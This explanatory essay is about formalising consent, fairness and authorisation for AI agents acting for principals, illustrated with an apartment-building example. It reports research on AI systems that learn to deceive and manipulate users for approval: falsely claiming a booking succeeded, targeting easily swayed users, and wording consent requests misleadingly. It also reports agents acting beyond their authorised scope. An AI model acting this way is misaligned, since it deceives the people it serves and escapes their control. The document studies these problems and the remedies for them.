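# Political principles as objectives for AI agents: formalising consent, fairness and representation

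## How a political principle becomes something an agent can follow

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions for someone, such as booking a room, paying a supplier or negotiating a price. The person or group it acts for is its principal, a term from law and economics for an employer, shareholder or voter who hands a task to somebody else. Acting for other people raises questions that political theorists have argued over for centuries, mostly about governments: what counts as permission to do something to a person (consent), how a group should share benefits and burdens (fairness), and what it takes to speak for someone else (representation). Philosophers, economists and computer scientists now try to write answers precise enough for a machine to follow.

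Suppose the ten residents of an apartment building put an agent in charge of their shared budget. One tells it to build a roof terrace, and another tells it to leave the roof alone and cut the monthly charges. Both residents are principals and both instructions are clear, but the agent cannot follow both. The family next door, who would hear noise from the terrace on warm evenings, is an affected party, meaning that the agent's actions affect them but they do not direct it. Reading the residents' messages more carefully will not resolve the conflict between the residents or make up for the lack of instructions from the family.

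### Where instructions run out

Language models, on which most current agents run, are poorly prepared for this situation. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that the usual chat format has a single slot for "the user", and that training on human feedback typically reduces people's preferences to one score. They tested 26 models on office scenarios involving several people. In one, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks the agent to carry on and post updates to a personal blog. Nearly every model followed instructions less accurately when the requests conflicted than when they were compatible. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 94.2% to 86.8%. GLM-5.3, the best model overall, fell by only three points.

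But the benchmark uses a fixed rule that higher rank wins, subject to the organisation's overall goals, so the drop measures how well a model applies a rule that somebody else chose. The residents of the building have no ranks, so that rule can't settle their disagreements. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of weighing people's preferences against each other to future work. They suspect that a model without an explicit rule for settling conflicts may side with whoever writes most assertively, which would be a poor way to decide how to spend a shared budget.

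An agent that negotiates for one person spends much of its time talking to someone who is not its principal. If it habitually helps whoever is speaking, it works against the person it represents. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) reports that, of 13 leading models tested in such settings, some refused far too much. Prompts and further training could make a model leak less to the other side or refuse fewer harmless requests, but none of the methods tried did both.

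Loyalty to the principal is not enough either, since the principal may want to do harm. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, in a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), describe alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what it ought to pursue) as a relation among four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. They say an assistant should be "loyal but not too loyal". It fails if it disproportionately favours the user at society's expense or the developer at the user's, or if it restricts the user too much for a collective goal. Applying this standard depends on what counts as disproportionate. Gabriel and Keeling recognise this and suggest that principles might help by defining the scope of each party's claims.

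LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, draws on economics to reach a similar conclusion. He separates three sources of misalignment: an objective that misses what people want, a lack of information about what the system is doing, and conflict among the people it serves or affects. Repairing one does not repair the others. The building's agent could have an exact objective and open accounts and still be misaligned because it works for six residents to the detriment of the other four. Improving its objective would only make it better at favouring those six.

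### Gabriel's argument of 2020

Instructions may not be enough to guide an agent. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six candidates for what an agent should follow, which people often confuse with one another.

An agent that aligns with instructions does literally what its principal tells it, which quickly goes wrong. In Gabriel's example, an agent trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners circled endlessly, collecting points, and never finished the race. An agent that aligns with expressed intentions does what its principal meant. This requires a good deal of knowledge about language and institutions, and the agent will still carry out ill-informed or cruel intentions.

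An agent could instead infer what its principal prefers from behaviour. Gabriel argues that this is technically difficult because many different sets of preferences explain the same behaviour equally well. Gabriel also raises several moral obstacles. People want things that hurt them, and they have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. People who have had little may also have learned not to want more. The agent could use the preferences a person would have if they were rational and fully informed. That would remove mistakes, but a well-informed person can still wish others harm.

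Aligning an agent with a person's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them, addresses self-harm but doesn't tell the agent what to do when people's interests conflict. Gabriel notes that stealing may be in someone's interest, but that doesn't entitle them to steal. He therefore turns to values, where the agent does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it. An advantage of this option is that it can include the others. For example, John Stuart Mill's harm principle leaves people free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else, so an agent could follow its principal's directions within that limit.

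In the best-known part of the paper, Gabriel addresses whose values AI should follow. He argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than to discover the true moral theory and install it. No current theory seems to capture the whole truth about morality. Even if one did, its supporters could not expect to convince everybody else, because reasonable people go on disagreeing about how to live, which the political philosopher John Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building one group's doctrine into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on the rest.

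Gabriel considers three ways of finding these principles. The first is to look for principles that people already agree on for different reasons, as many do on human rights. The second is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. Gabriel guesses that they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst off. The third is to combine people's actual views, by adding them up or through voting and debate. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling object to the common formula that AI should be "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that it gives too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that it leaves out the need to justify a system's actions to the people it affects. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value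 Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) argues that today's main alignment methods do not provide this justification where people reasonably disagree.

People disagree about what "fair" means, as Gabriel largely accepts. He cites a comparison of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found that they converged on a handful of principles, including justice and fairness, but diverged on what those principles meant and how to apply them. Two people can both endorse fairness while one means only unbiased procedures and the other also cares who ends up with the benefits. This is a good reason to write principles as formulas. A formula will not settle the disagreement, but whoever writes it has to choose one meaning, and everyone can then see which one they chose.

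### Policies, objectives and constraints

A little notation is enough to start with. Write a for an action and A for the set of actions open to the agent. Each person i has a utility uᵢ(a), a number that measures how good the action is for that person. The agent's policy is its rule for getting from a situation to an action. An objective J(a) is a quantity that the agent's designers build or train it to make as large as possible. A constraint is a condition that rules actions out whatever they would add to the objective. If F is the set of actions that pass every constraint, the agent's problem is:

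choose the a in F that makes J(a) largest.

Yang and colleagues write the problem of serving several people in this form. Their objective is a weighted sum, Σ wᵢuᵢ(a), where Σ means "add up over all persons i" and the weight wᵢ sets how much person i counts. Their F removes actions that break rules about rank or confidentiality. The political part is choosing the weights and the rules, which someone has to do because the mathematics doesn't supply them.

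In reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, the system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Gabriel observes that this suits moral theories based on maximising something, above all utilitarianism. It suits rights less well, because a right is supposed to hold even when breaking it would do more good in total. Methods for training under constraints exist, but designers must specify the constraints fully in advance, and the trained system tends to respect them only approximately. Gabriel therefore doubts that engineers can first solve the technical problem and then give the system whatever values they like.

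### One principle in four forms

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, reviewed 60 papers to see how computer scientists had turned ethical principles into "operationalizable rules". The systems they found mostly choose an action by checking it against rules or weighing its consequences, and a few try to develop virtues. Rules correspond to the constraint described above, and consequences to the objective. Many political principles concern how a group reaches a decision, so they need two more forms. A principle can also be an axiom, which is a precisely stated property that a method of collective decision may have or lack, or a procedure that the agent runs.

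One such principle is that the agent must not harm anyone without their consent. Suppose replacing a building's worn-out lift will put it out of service for a month, and one resident on the top floor cannot manage the stairs. She loses 4 units of utility, and the building as a whole gains 30 units after subtracting her loss. Let hᵢ(a) be the harm that action a does to person i, compared with leaving things as they are. Let cᵢ(a) be 1 if person i has agreed to the action and 0 otherwise.

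As a term in the objective, the principle becomes a penalty:

J(a) = Σ uᵢ(a) − λ Σ (1 − cᵢ(a)) hᵢ(a)

The number λ sets the penalty for each unit of harm done without agreement. If λ is 2, the penalty is 8 and the agent replaces the lift, for a net gain of 22. If λ is 10, the penalty is 40 and the agent leaves the lift alone. The decision changes when λ is 7.5. Whatever the value of λ, a large enough benefit to the others will outweigh the penalty, so an agent of this kind treats her refusal as something to weigh against that benefit.

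As a constraint, the principle removes an action a from F unless every person i has either hᵢ(a) = 0 or cᵢ(a) = 1, however large the benefit. On a short, fixed list of actions with known results, a penalty with a very high λ can produce the same behaviour. The two approaches differ when results are uncertain. Suppose a repair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring a passer-by. An agent that maximises the expected value of the penalised objective counts only a thousandth of the usual penalty and will often go ahead. A strict constraint forbids the repair and almost everything else, since even changing a light bulb in the stairwell carries some risk. Somebody must then decide how much risk counts as harm.

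The axiom applies to aggregation rules rather than to individual decisions. An aggregation rule takes a report from every person and returns one collective result, as a voting system does. A rule satisfies the axiom if, for every possible combination of reports, it never selects an option that someone reports as harmful to them and does not agree to. A designer can therefore check whether a rule protects objectors before any resident has made a report. If another resident reports that keeping the broken lift harms him, every option has an objector and no rule can satisfy the axiom, unless the designer stipulates that leaving things as they are never counts as harm. An agent whose rule does satisfy the axiom gives a veto to the woman on the top floor, but it also gives one to a resident who merely claims to suffer.

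As a procedure, the principle tells the agent to find out whom the work would harm, explain it to them, ask for their consent, wait for the answer, and go ahead only if they agree. The woman might refuse, then ask whether the budget could pay for her to stay somewhere else that month. If that is added, she agrees, and the agent carries out a plan that was not on its original list. The result depends on whom the agent thinks to ask, how it puts the question and whether she feels free to say no, as well as on the utilities. Designers rely heavily on this form for systems in which several agents answer to different people. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating such agents, allows conflicts to end in mutual agreement, in a policy that the principals accepted beforehand, or with an arbiter whom they all recognise.

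A working system would probably mix these, using a procedure to collect agreement and a constraint to check the record of it. Someone must still judge what the words mean, such as whether having to use the stairs for a month harms a healthy resident on the second floor. The notation above doesn't answer that question, because it takes hᵢ(a) as given. Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that a general principle rarely determines how it should be applied.

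### Ten residents and one budget

The building's agent can fund only one of three options: a roof terrace, a laundry room, or lower monthly charges for everyone. The residents fall into three groups, and everyone within a group has the same tastes. Each number below is an option's utility to one resident in a group.

| Group | Residents | Roof terrace | Laundry room | Lower charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
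| A | 6 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Some methods of collective choice do not use utilities. Instead, each person reports only which options are acceptable to them, which formal models treat as approving those options. Here, a resident approves any option worth at least 5 to them.

The table depends on three generous assumptions. The first is that the agent knows the residents' utilities, when a real agent would have to estimate them from what residents say and do. The second is that utilities are comparable, so that 5 units for the resident in group C are worth as much as 5 units for anyone in group A. Without this, adding utilities across people has no meaning. The third is that everyone reports truthfully, though a resident who knows how the agent decides may do better by exaggerating.

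## The consent of one person as a condition on action

A resident called Ana asks her building's agent to post a group photograph from a party on the building's public web page. Her neighbour Ben is also in the picture and would be exposed by the post, so the agent has to work out whether it may follow her instruction. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) uses photo sharing to illustrate this problem and argues that an agent should ideally have the consent of everyone its action might harm.

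Consent is a person's act of permitting something that would otherwise wrong them. It distinguishes borrowing a bicycle from stealing it, though the two would look the same to a passer-by. Consent changes what one person owes another, and legal philosophers call the ability to make such a change a normative power.

Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal scholar of the early twentieth century, complained that lawyers used the word "right" for four different things. *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It* (Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2026) builds on his distinctions. Ben has a claim if the agent owes him a duty. The agent has a freedom to do something if it owes Ben no duty to refrain from it. Ben has a power if he can change the agent's duties, and an immunity if the agent cannot change his. When Ben consents, he uses a power to give up a claim.

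Hohfeld added that some rights consist of many such relations. A landowner has a separate claim against each person that they stay off her land, so letting the postman in doesn't give a salesman permission to enter. Ben can likewise release the building's agent from its duty without releasing anyone else, and Ana can't release the agent on his behalf.

### Mistakes about consent

Some philosophers treat consent as a mental state, so that Ben consents when he decides to allow the post. Others treat it as a communication, so that he consents when he says he allows it. Singh argues that the first view does not explain how a private decision could change the duties of somebody who cannot know about it, and that the second explains this well but accounts poorly for mistakes.

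Suppose an agent asks Ben whether it may post a picture, and he taps "yes" by accident while answering several messages. If consent is a communication, he has consented and has no complaint when the agent posts it, which seems wrong. If consent is a mental state, he has not consented, and the agent wrongs him by posting the picture even though it had good reason to think he agreed. Now suppose Ben is happy for the picture to be posted but taps "no" by accident, and the agent posts it anyway. The mental-state view implies that the agent has done nothing wrong, though most people would still blame it.

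The legal philosopher Larry Alexander, whom Singh cites, separates wrongdoing from culpability. Wrongdoing means acting without the person's actual mental consent, and culpability means acting without believing that the person consents. The agent that relied on the mistaken "yes" therefore wronged Ben innocently, while the agent that ignored the mistaken "no" was culpable even though Ben was willing. Designers can do more about culpability, since an agent has only Ben's message to go on. They can have the agent treat the tap as evidence of consent and ask again when a mistake would do serious harm. Courts usually examine consent after something has gone wrong, as Singh observes, but an agent has to judge it before it acts.

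### When consent is valid

Singh lists nine criteria for valid consent and groups them by three standards that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas applied to communication. The objective standard concerns what happened, the subjective standard concerns the mind of the person consenting, and the practical standard concerns whether the social setting makes the consent acceptable. The last column applies the criteria to the photograph.

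| Criterion | What it requires | Standard | What the agent could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Ben communicates his consent | Objective | His message |
| Free will | Nobody coerces him | Objective | A threat in messages it handles, but not one made on the stairs |
| Capacity | He is mentally fit to decide | Subjective | Very little, since a confused reply is weak evidence |
| Cognition | He believes he is consenting and intends to | Subjective | How he describes what he agreed to, if it asks |
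| Attention | He has his mind on the question | Subjective | Whether he opened the picture, and for how long |
| True beliefs | He knows the relevant facts | Subjective | What it told him, but not what he understood |
| Statutes | He meets legal conditions, such as a minimum age | Practical | A verified record, if one exists |
| Power | The party asking does not dominate him | Practical | Formal ties, such as landlord and tenant |
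| Honesty | The party asking does not mislead him | Practical | Its own messages, but not what Ana told him |

Software commonly checks only the first row, because a click is easy to record. Honesty deserves more attention than it gets, since an agent can log all of its own messages and an outsider can inspect them. The agent has only indirect signs of whether the subjective criteria are met, and Singh sets no threshold for how much attention or understanding is enough. He also asks whether it is right to rely on a desperate person's consent. A tenant who badly needs money might agree, fully informed and unthreatened, to appear in an advertisement for the building, and people would still disagree about whether the agent should go ahead.

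### From a duty to a permission

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission, gives a way of writing down what Ben's consent changes. Let g be the agent, b Ben, r any reader of the web page, and φ the fact that the photograph would reveal, namely that Ben was at the party. Markovich and colleagues use four operators, which apply to any statement ψ:

- O(g→b) ψ means that g owes b a duty that ψ. It is true if ψ holds in every possible situation in which g does what it owes b.
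- E(g) ψ means that g sees to it that ψ.
- K(r) ψ means that r knows that ψ. It is true if ψ holds in every situation that r's knowledge leaves open.
- ◇ψ means that ψ is possible. ◇K(r) φ therefore means that r could know φ, or has access to it.

The agent's default duty is then:

O(g→b) ¬E(g) ◇K(r) φ

The sign ¬ means "not", so the agent owes Ben a duty not to make the fact accessible to r. An ordinary obligation operator would show only that posting is wrong. The arrow adds that posting wrongs Ben, which is why the agent needs his consent and not Ana's. When he consents, the duty lapses:

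¬O(g→b) ¬E(g) ◇K(r) φ

Logicians shorten this to P(g→b) E(g) ◇K(r) φ, which means that, as far as Ben is concerned, the agent may make the fact accessible. Ben's power to consent is his ability to bring about this permission, written ◇E(b) P(g→b) E(g) ◇K(r) φ.

Markovich and colleagues write similar formulas for people who cannot avoid being seen, such as someone who depends on a helper at home. The helper has access to private facts, but the person can still forbid the helper to pass them on. Another of their formulas requires whoever controls a system to make sure Ben knows whether a given person has access. The building's agent could meet that duty and still publish the photograph against his wishes.

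Markovich and colleagues' formula for control over access is flawed because it gives Ben control only over readers who are already shut out. They write his ability to shut out a reader r as ◇E(b) ¬◇K(r) φ, meaning that he can make it impossible for r to know φ. This requires a possible situation in which r's knowing φ is impossible. But they adopt a standard set of rules for ◇, called S5, under which anything impossible in one possible situation is impossible in all of them, so r could never have known φ in the first place. They call their logic a first step and expect to revise it where it has counterintuitive consequences.

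The flaw arises because the formalism leaves out time. Access changes when somebody posts a picture, and a duty changes when somebody consents, so the formalism needs to represent the situation before and after each event. Markovich and colleagues also set aside context, although Ben may be happy for his neighbours, but not his employer, to know where he was. They leave for later work the ways weightier considerations can override a right.

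### Purpose, time and withdrawal

A fuller statement adds the missing parts. As far as Ben is concerned, the agent may do x for purpose p at time t if and only if:

- Ben gave a valid consent at some time t₁, no later than t;
- that consent covers both x and p;
- Ben has not withdrawn it by time t.

If any condition fails, the default duty still applies. For a group photograph, the conditions must hold for each person in the picture. Whether a group can consent as a body is a separate question.

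In *Consent verification monitoring*, Robol, Breaux and colleagues (2022) built software that checks most of these conditions. They use description logic, a language for sorting things into nested classes. This suits consent because people tend to agree to something broad, such as "pictures of me", while the agent needs to know whether that covers one particular picture. Each consent in their model has a type of data, the person the data describes, a recipient and a starting time. The recipient's role stands in for the purpose, so "advertiser" means use for advertising. Withdrawal ends the period that began at the starting time.

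Suppose Ben agrees in June that the agent may use pictures of him on the web page. Somebody takes the party photograph in July, and Ben withdraws his consent in August. If the withdrawal is non-retroactive, the agent may collect no new pictures but may go on using the one from July. If it is retroactive, the agent loses access to the July picture as well. The same distinction applies to granting consent, so a retroactive consent in June would also cover a picture from the previous winter.

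Robol and colleagues read the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, as requiring only non-retroactive withdrawal. This reading is generous to organisations and fits poorly with their own remark that an organisation must quickly block access once a person withdraws consent. Ben probably wants the July picture taken down. Even a retroactive withdrawal only stops the agent from using the picture, since the model does not cover deletion, and it doesn't affect copies that readers have saved.

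Overlapping consents can also surprise people. In one of their cases, a person withdraws consent to real-time location data collection, but the company may still collect driving routes because the person consented to that separately. The program applies the recorded consents correctly, but the person may well have believed they had refused everything.

Description logic also treats any fact missing from the record as unknown, not false. The absence of a recorded withdrawal therefore doesn't prove that consent still stands, so the model needs an explicit end for each period. A positive answer to a query guarantees only that consent covers some part of the request. An agent that asks whether it may use "pictures of Ben" could get a "yes" because he once agreed to one kind of picture, so it must ask about the exact picture and purpose.

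In a simulation of one person's history, a check took 2.7 seconds after 90 days and 6.7 seconds after a year. Robol and colleagues consider this fast enough for a daily check. But the software does not check whether each consent is valid, so it records Ben's accidental tap as a "yes". It also relies on someone to record whom the data describes. If Ana's photograph is entered as data about Ana, her consent is enough to release it.

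Consent can be valid, current and correctly recorded but still leave the agent unsure what it may do. Suppose Ben replies, "Fine, as long as my employer doesn't see it." *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) analyses this kind of permission using the example of a factory that may discharge any amount of a pollutant into a river "as long as the fish is not killed". More than 100 grams a day kills the fish, and a second factory upstream may discharge up to 60 grams a day. If the permission covers only actions that ensure the fish survive, the first factory's daily limit is 40 grams. If it covers every action that leaves them some chance of surviving, the limit is 100 grams.

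Ben's reply has the same two readings, and he probably meant neither. If the agent must ensure that his employer doesn't see the picture, it can hardly show it to anyone, because anyone who sees it might pass it on. If the agent only has to leave it possible that his employer won't see the picture, it may put it on the public page.

The word "or" also causes a problem. In standard deontic logic, permission to post the picture on the page implies permission to post it on the page or sell it to an advertiser. In ordinary speech, permission to do one thing or another lets the hearer choose either. An agent that applied both rules would conclude from permission to post the picture that it may sell it. Shi avoids this by giving each kind of permission its own operator.

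### Silence and the tick box

The agent might infer consent without an explicit answer. Ben saw the camera and stayed in the picture, so perhaps he consented tacitly. John Locke made the best-known argument of this kind in the seventeenth century. He held that a government may rule only those who consent to it, and he counted living in its territory as tacit consent. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected in the 1960s that this makes the requirement empty, because governments then rule people who do not consent just as they rule people who do. She thought the moral quality of the government mattered more, which moves the question towards hypothetical consent, or what people would have reason to agree to.

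Her objection suggests that an agent can test for consent by asking what Ben would have done if he had been unwilling. If he would have stayed in the picture either way, perhaps to avoid a scene, his staying is no evidence that he agreed. His silence can be some evidence of agreement if he knew that the agent would post the picture unless he objected, and could object easily, but it is very little evidence if he never saw the message.

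Online services usually ask users for a sign of agreement, but that sign often carries little information. Alan Westin's 1967 work on privacy established the doctrine of notice and choice, under which an organisation respects people's privacy if it tells them what it will do with their data and asks them to agree. According to Singh, the doctrine spread because it is easy to implement. Users can't work out how companies will share and combine their information, and they accept whatever terms they are offered because these are complicated and not negotiable. By Singh's criteria, clicking to agree meets the condition of visibility but often fails those of true beliefs, attention and power.

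Consent also depends on context. Someone may gladly disclose their HIV status on a dating app but not want an insurer to have it, an example Markovich and colleagues take from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. They report that the dating app Grindr was fined 6.2 million euros in 2021 for a violation of this kind. Better notices may not help much. Robol and colleagues cite work by Alessandro Acquisti and others, who found that people are unsure of the consequences of their privacy choices, judge those choices differently in different settings, and can be influenced by commercial interests. They also cite a study that found that small changes to a privacy pop-up strongly affected how people responded.

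### When the agent gains from a "yes"

Small changes in the wording of a request for consent matter more when the system making the request also learns which wording works. In the earlier lift example, the woman on the top floor cannot manage the stairs. With a penalty of 2 for each unit of harm, replacing the lift scores 22 without her consent and 30 with it, so her consent adds 8 to the agent's score. If the agent may not act at all without her consent, her consent adds the full 30. The stricter rule protects her answer better, but it also gives the agent more reason to try to change it.

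Suppose a plain request succeeds half the time, and one that leaves out how long the work will take succeeds four times in five. The plain request scores 15 on average and the misleading one 24, so an agent built to maximise its score will send the misleading one. The rule requires her agreement but does not limit how the agent may obtain it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the general problem by treating a person's preferences as part of the situation that an AI system can change. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises the total of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

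They define a system as influencing someone if that person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. An objective gives an incentive for influence if every policy that scores best on it influences the person. They also prove a theorem for cases where a person can change irreversibly from one set of preferences to another. If the person's average long-run reward is higher after the change by more than some margin, a system that maximises reward as the person experiences it will cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Permissions that last for years are worrying because the reward an agent gains over that time could far exceed what it loses by applying a little pressure at the start.

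In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model's attempts to book tickets failed, and users tended to react badly when told. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the bad consequences, and more of them went ahead.

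When only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with nearly everyone else. It often did no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. The users were language models, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic, so the experiment does not show how often deployed systems behave this way. The model did not ask for consent in the legal sense, but it learned to give selective information when this led to better ratings, and a reward for obtaining consent would create the same pressure.

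### Testing the remedies

If the agent planned less far ahead, it would lose some of the incentive to manipulate, since it would gain nothing from slow manipulation. But Carroll and colleagues show that a shorter planning horizon can encourage other kinds of manipulation. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because clickbait attracts attention immediately and the loss of trust comes later. Similarly, an agent that cares only about Ben's answer today has a reason to hide a drawback that he will discover tomorrow.

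Another approach is to change which of Ben's preferences count. If the agent judges by what he wanted at the start, it may hold him to an old refusal after he has sincerely changed his mind. It will count successful manipulation as success if it judges by what he thinks at the end. Carroll and colleagues also consider the preferences he would have developed without the system, but an agent that used these would not help him improve on them. Adding a strict ban on influence leaves doing nothing as the only acceptable policy in most of their examples. The ban is especially awkward for consent, because asking a question can change a person's mind.

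The most cautious proposal from Carroll and colleagues, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. This would prevent the agent from wearing Ben down and then citing his new opinion, but it could also stop the agent from acting on a change of mind that he reached for good reasons. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that the rule would often recommend inaction, and Carroll and colleagues concede that in many settings inaction may be the only policy it allows.

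Kanwal and Tran would allow influence within limits. Their main constraint compares a person's expected preferences under the agent's policy with those under a baseline. The difference must stay below δ at each step, and the sum of the differences must not exceed a budget B. This constraint suits gradual changes better than it suits consent. If Ben is only slightly against posting the picture, a shift well within δ is enough to turn his refusal into a "yes".

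Two of their other constraints also have gaps. One forbids the agent to increase a person's factual errors, so an agent complies even if it says nothing when Ben wrongly believes that only residents can see the web page. The other requires that the person can endorse what happened in retrospect, but it uses the preferences they hold at the end, which the agent may have shaped. The limit on influence might rule out some of these cases, depending on the values chosen. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of distance and the tolerances open, and they report no experiments.

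Williams and colleagues tested remedies during training. Mixing in safety data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly while improving the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using a second language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

A more promising step is to have someone other than the agent word the request. Kanwal and Tran distinguish what a system does from how it presents information and asks for input, and they make designers and institutions responsible for the second. Someone with no stake in the lift could write the request to the woman on the top floor, including how long the work will take, and the designers could stop rewarding the agent for her agreement. They would also have to limit how often it may ask. If there is a one in ten chance that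 she gives way each time, an agent that may ask twenty times has about an 88% chance of getting a "yes".

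## Keeping an agent within what its principal authorised

Ben could look at the photograph before he answered, but a principal who hands over a whole task usually can't review the agent's actions first, because the agent has not yet worked out what it will do. When Ana tells an agent to "sort out my travel" for a wedding in Lisbon, she agrees in advance to a class of actions, most of which she will never see. This advance consent is called authorisation, and the class of actions it covers is its scope.

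If S is the scope of Ana's authorisation, the agent may take an action a on her behalf only if a belongs to S. The conditions for valid consent still apply, but specifying S is the harder problem, because Ana never listed every action in it and could not have. She also can't authorise what isn't hers to permit, which still rules out publishing Ben's photograph.

### Authority in agency law

Courts have long dealt with this problem in cases where one person acts for another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of agency law, a summary that US courts often follow, describes an agent as someone who acts on another's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to AI agents. The legal rules concern people, and it is unsettled how far they extend to software, but their distinctions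 are useful.

Express authority covers what the principal has stated. Implied authority covers what she has not stated but the agent can reasonably take her to want, given the task, the usual practice and the steps needed to carry it out. Apparent authority exists when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for her.

Suppose Ana gives her agent the log-in for a hotel site and tells it to spend no more than 100 euros a night, and it books a room for 180. Ana didn't authorise this. But if she has paid for the agent's bookings at the same hotel before, and the hotel didn't know about the limit, a court might well make her pay for this one too, under the doctrine of apparent authority. The doctrine protects the hotel, and it can make Ana liable for a booking she didn't want. Designers are mistaken when they treat a working password as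 permission, because the site accepts the booking if the log-in is valid, whether or not Ana authorised it.

"Sort out my travel" gives the agent little express authority, so nearly all of its authority must be implied. Searching for flights is surely included. Buying a non-refundable ticket probably is, if the date of the wedding is fixed and the price is ordinary. It is unclear whether the agent may cancel a dental appointment that clashes with the flight, or book a flight a day early to save 200 euros. A human assistant would rely on experience with Ana and on what assistants normally do, but software agents have little settled custom to follow.

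Careful reviewers can disagree about what an instruction implicitly authorises. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test cases, a performer asks an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of past shows. The AI agent also sends the venues, cities, ticket tiers and a short memo. A human reviewer and a language model reviewing the same log agreed on what the AI agent had sent, but the human judged that the extra details went beyond the instruction, while the model treated them as ordinary context.

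### Grants that cannot grow

Conventional software avoids the problem by listing permissions in advance. With OAuth, the standard that lets one online service use an account on another, the user approves a token that carries a fixed list of permitted operations. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that this works poorly for agents, because an agent may come up with actions that nobody listed and a token's permissions stay the same when circumstances change.

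One approach models delegation on a contract. A grant specifies who gives the authority, who receives it, which resources it covers and what conditions apply, such as an expiry time or a restriction to secure hardware. The software checks those conditions when the agent acts. The agent also has an identity separate from its principal's, so that the log can record whether the agent or the principal took an action.

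An agent may pass some of its authority to another agent, but the scope must narrow along the chain, a property that security engineers call attenuation. Let S₀ be what the principal may do herself and Sₖ the scope of the k-th grant in the chain. Then:

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ

The sign ⊇ means "contains everything in". Suppose the ten residents let their agent spend up to 5,000 euros on maintenance before the end of December. Their agent can authorise a purchasing agent to spend 800 euros on paint by Friday, but not to spend 6,000 euros or to continue into January.

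Containment alone does not cap combined spending. If the building's agent gives ten purchasing agents 800 euros each, every grant is below the 5,000-euro limit, but together they come to 8,000 euros. The residents also need a condition on the total that all the agents have spent so far.

### One e-mail and five possible permissions

Many agents reach e-mail, files and other software through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for connecting language models to tools. The protocol requires the application that runs the agent to get the user's consent before using a tool, but leaves the form of that consent to the application. Applications usually offer a choice between "Allow once" and "Always allow". Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, object that "Always allow" covers everything the agent does with a tool. Someone who chooses it so that an agent can use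 a code-hosting tool to look at one public bug report may also have given the agent access to every private project the tool can reach.

Suppose the building's agent wants to e-mail the lift inspection report to a repair firm. A resident who handles the building's paperwork could answer with any of these grants:

| Grant | What the agent could later send without asking |
|---|---|
| Always allow the e-mail tool | Any file to anyone, including the residents' bank details |
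| Any building file to the repair firm | The residents' phone list, to the firm |
| Any file in the lift folder to the repair firm | Last year's inspection report, to the firm |
| This report to the repair firm | The same report again |
| Allow once | Nothing |

The top row is permission per tool and the bottom row is permission per use. Li and colleagues wrote a program, ConLeash, that sits between an agent and its tools and offers the user grants like those in the middle. When the user picks one, ConLeash stores it as a rule and allows later calls that fit the rule.

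To decide what fits, ConLeash describes each tool call φ by four labels: where the data comes from (lᵢ), where it goes (lₒ), whether it is sensitive (τ), and what the call does (E), such as reading, writing or deleting. A new call falls within an approved boundary φ′ if every part of it does:

φ ⊑ φ′ if and only if lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′, lₒ ⊑ lₒ′, τ ⊑ τ′ and E ⊑ E′

Here ⊑ means "is no broader than". Suppose the resident chose the third row, which covers files that are not sensitive. Last year's report passes on all four labels. The phone list is in another folder, so the call is too broad on lᵢ and the program asks for permission. If the agent copies the phone numbers into a new file in the lift folder, the location is now allowed, but the copy inherits the "sensitive" label, so the program asks again.

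These four labels don't distinguish the repair firm from a newspaper, since both are outside the building's network. ConLeash therefore also stores a pattern for the particular folder and recipient. Users can add prohibitions in ordinary language, such as "never send bank details outside the building", and no later approval overrides them. On 984 partly synthetic sequences of tool calls, ConLeash made the right decision at 98.2% of steps.

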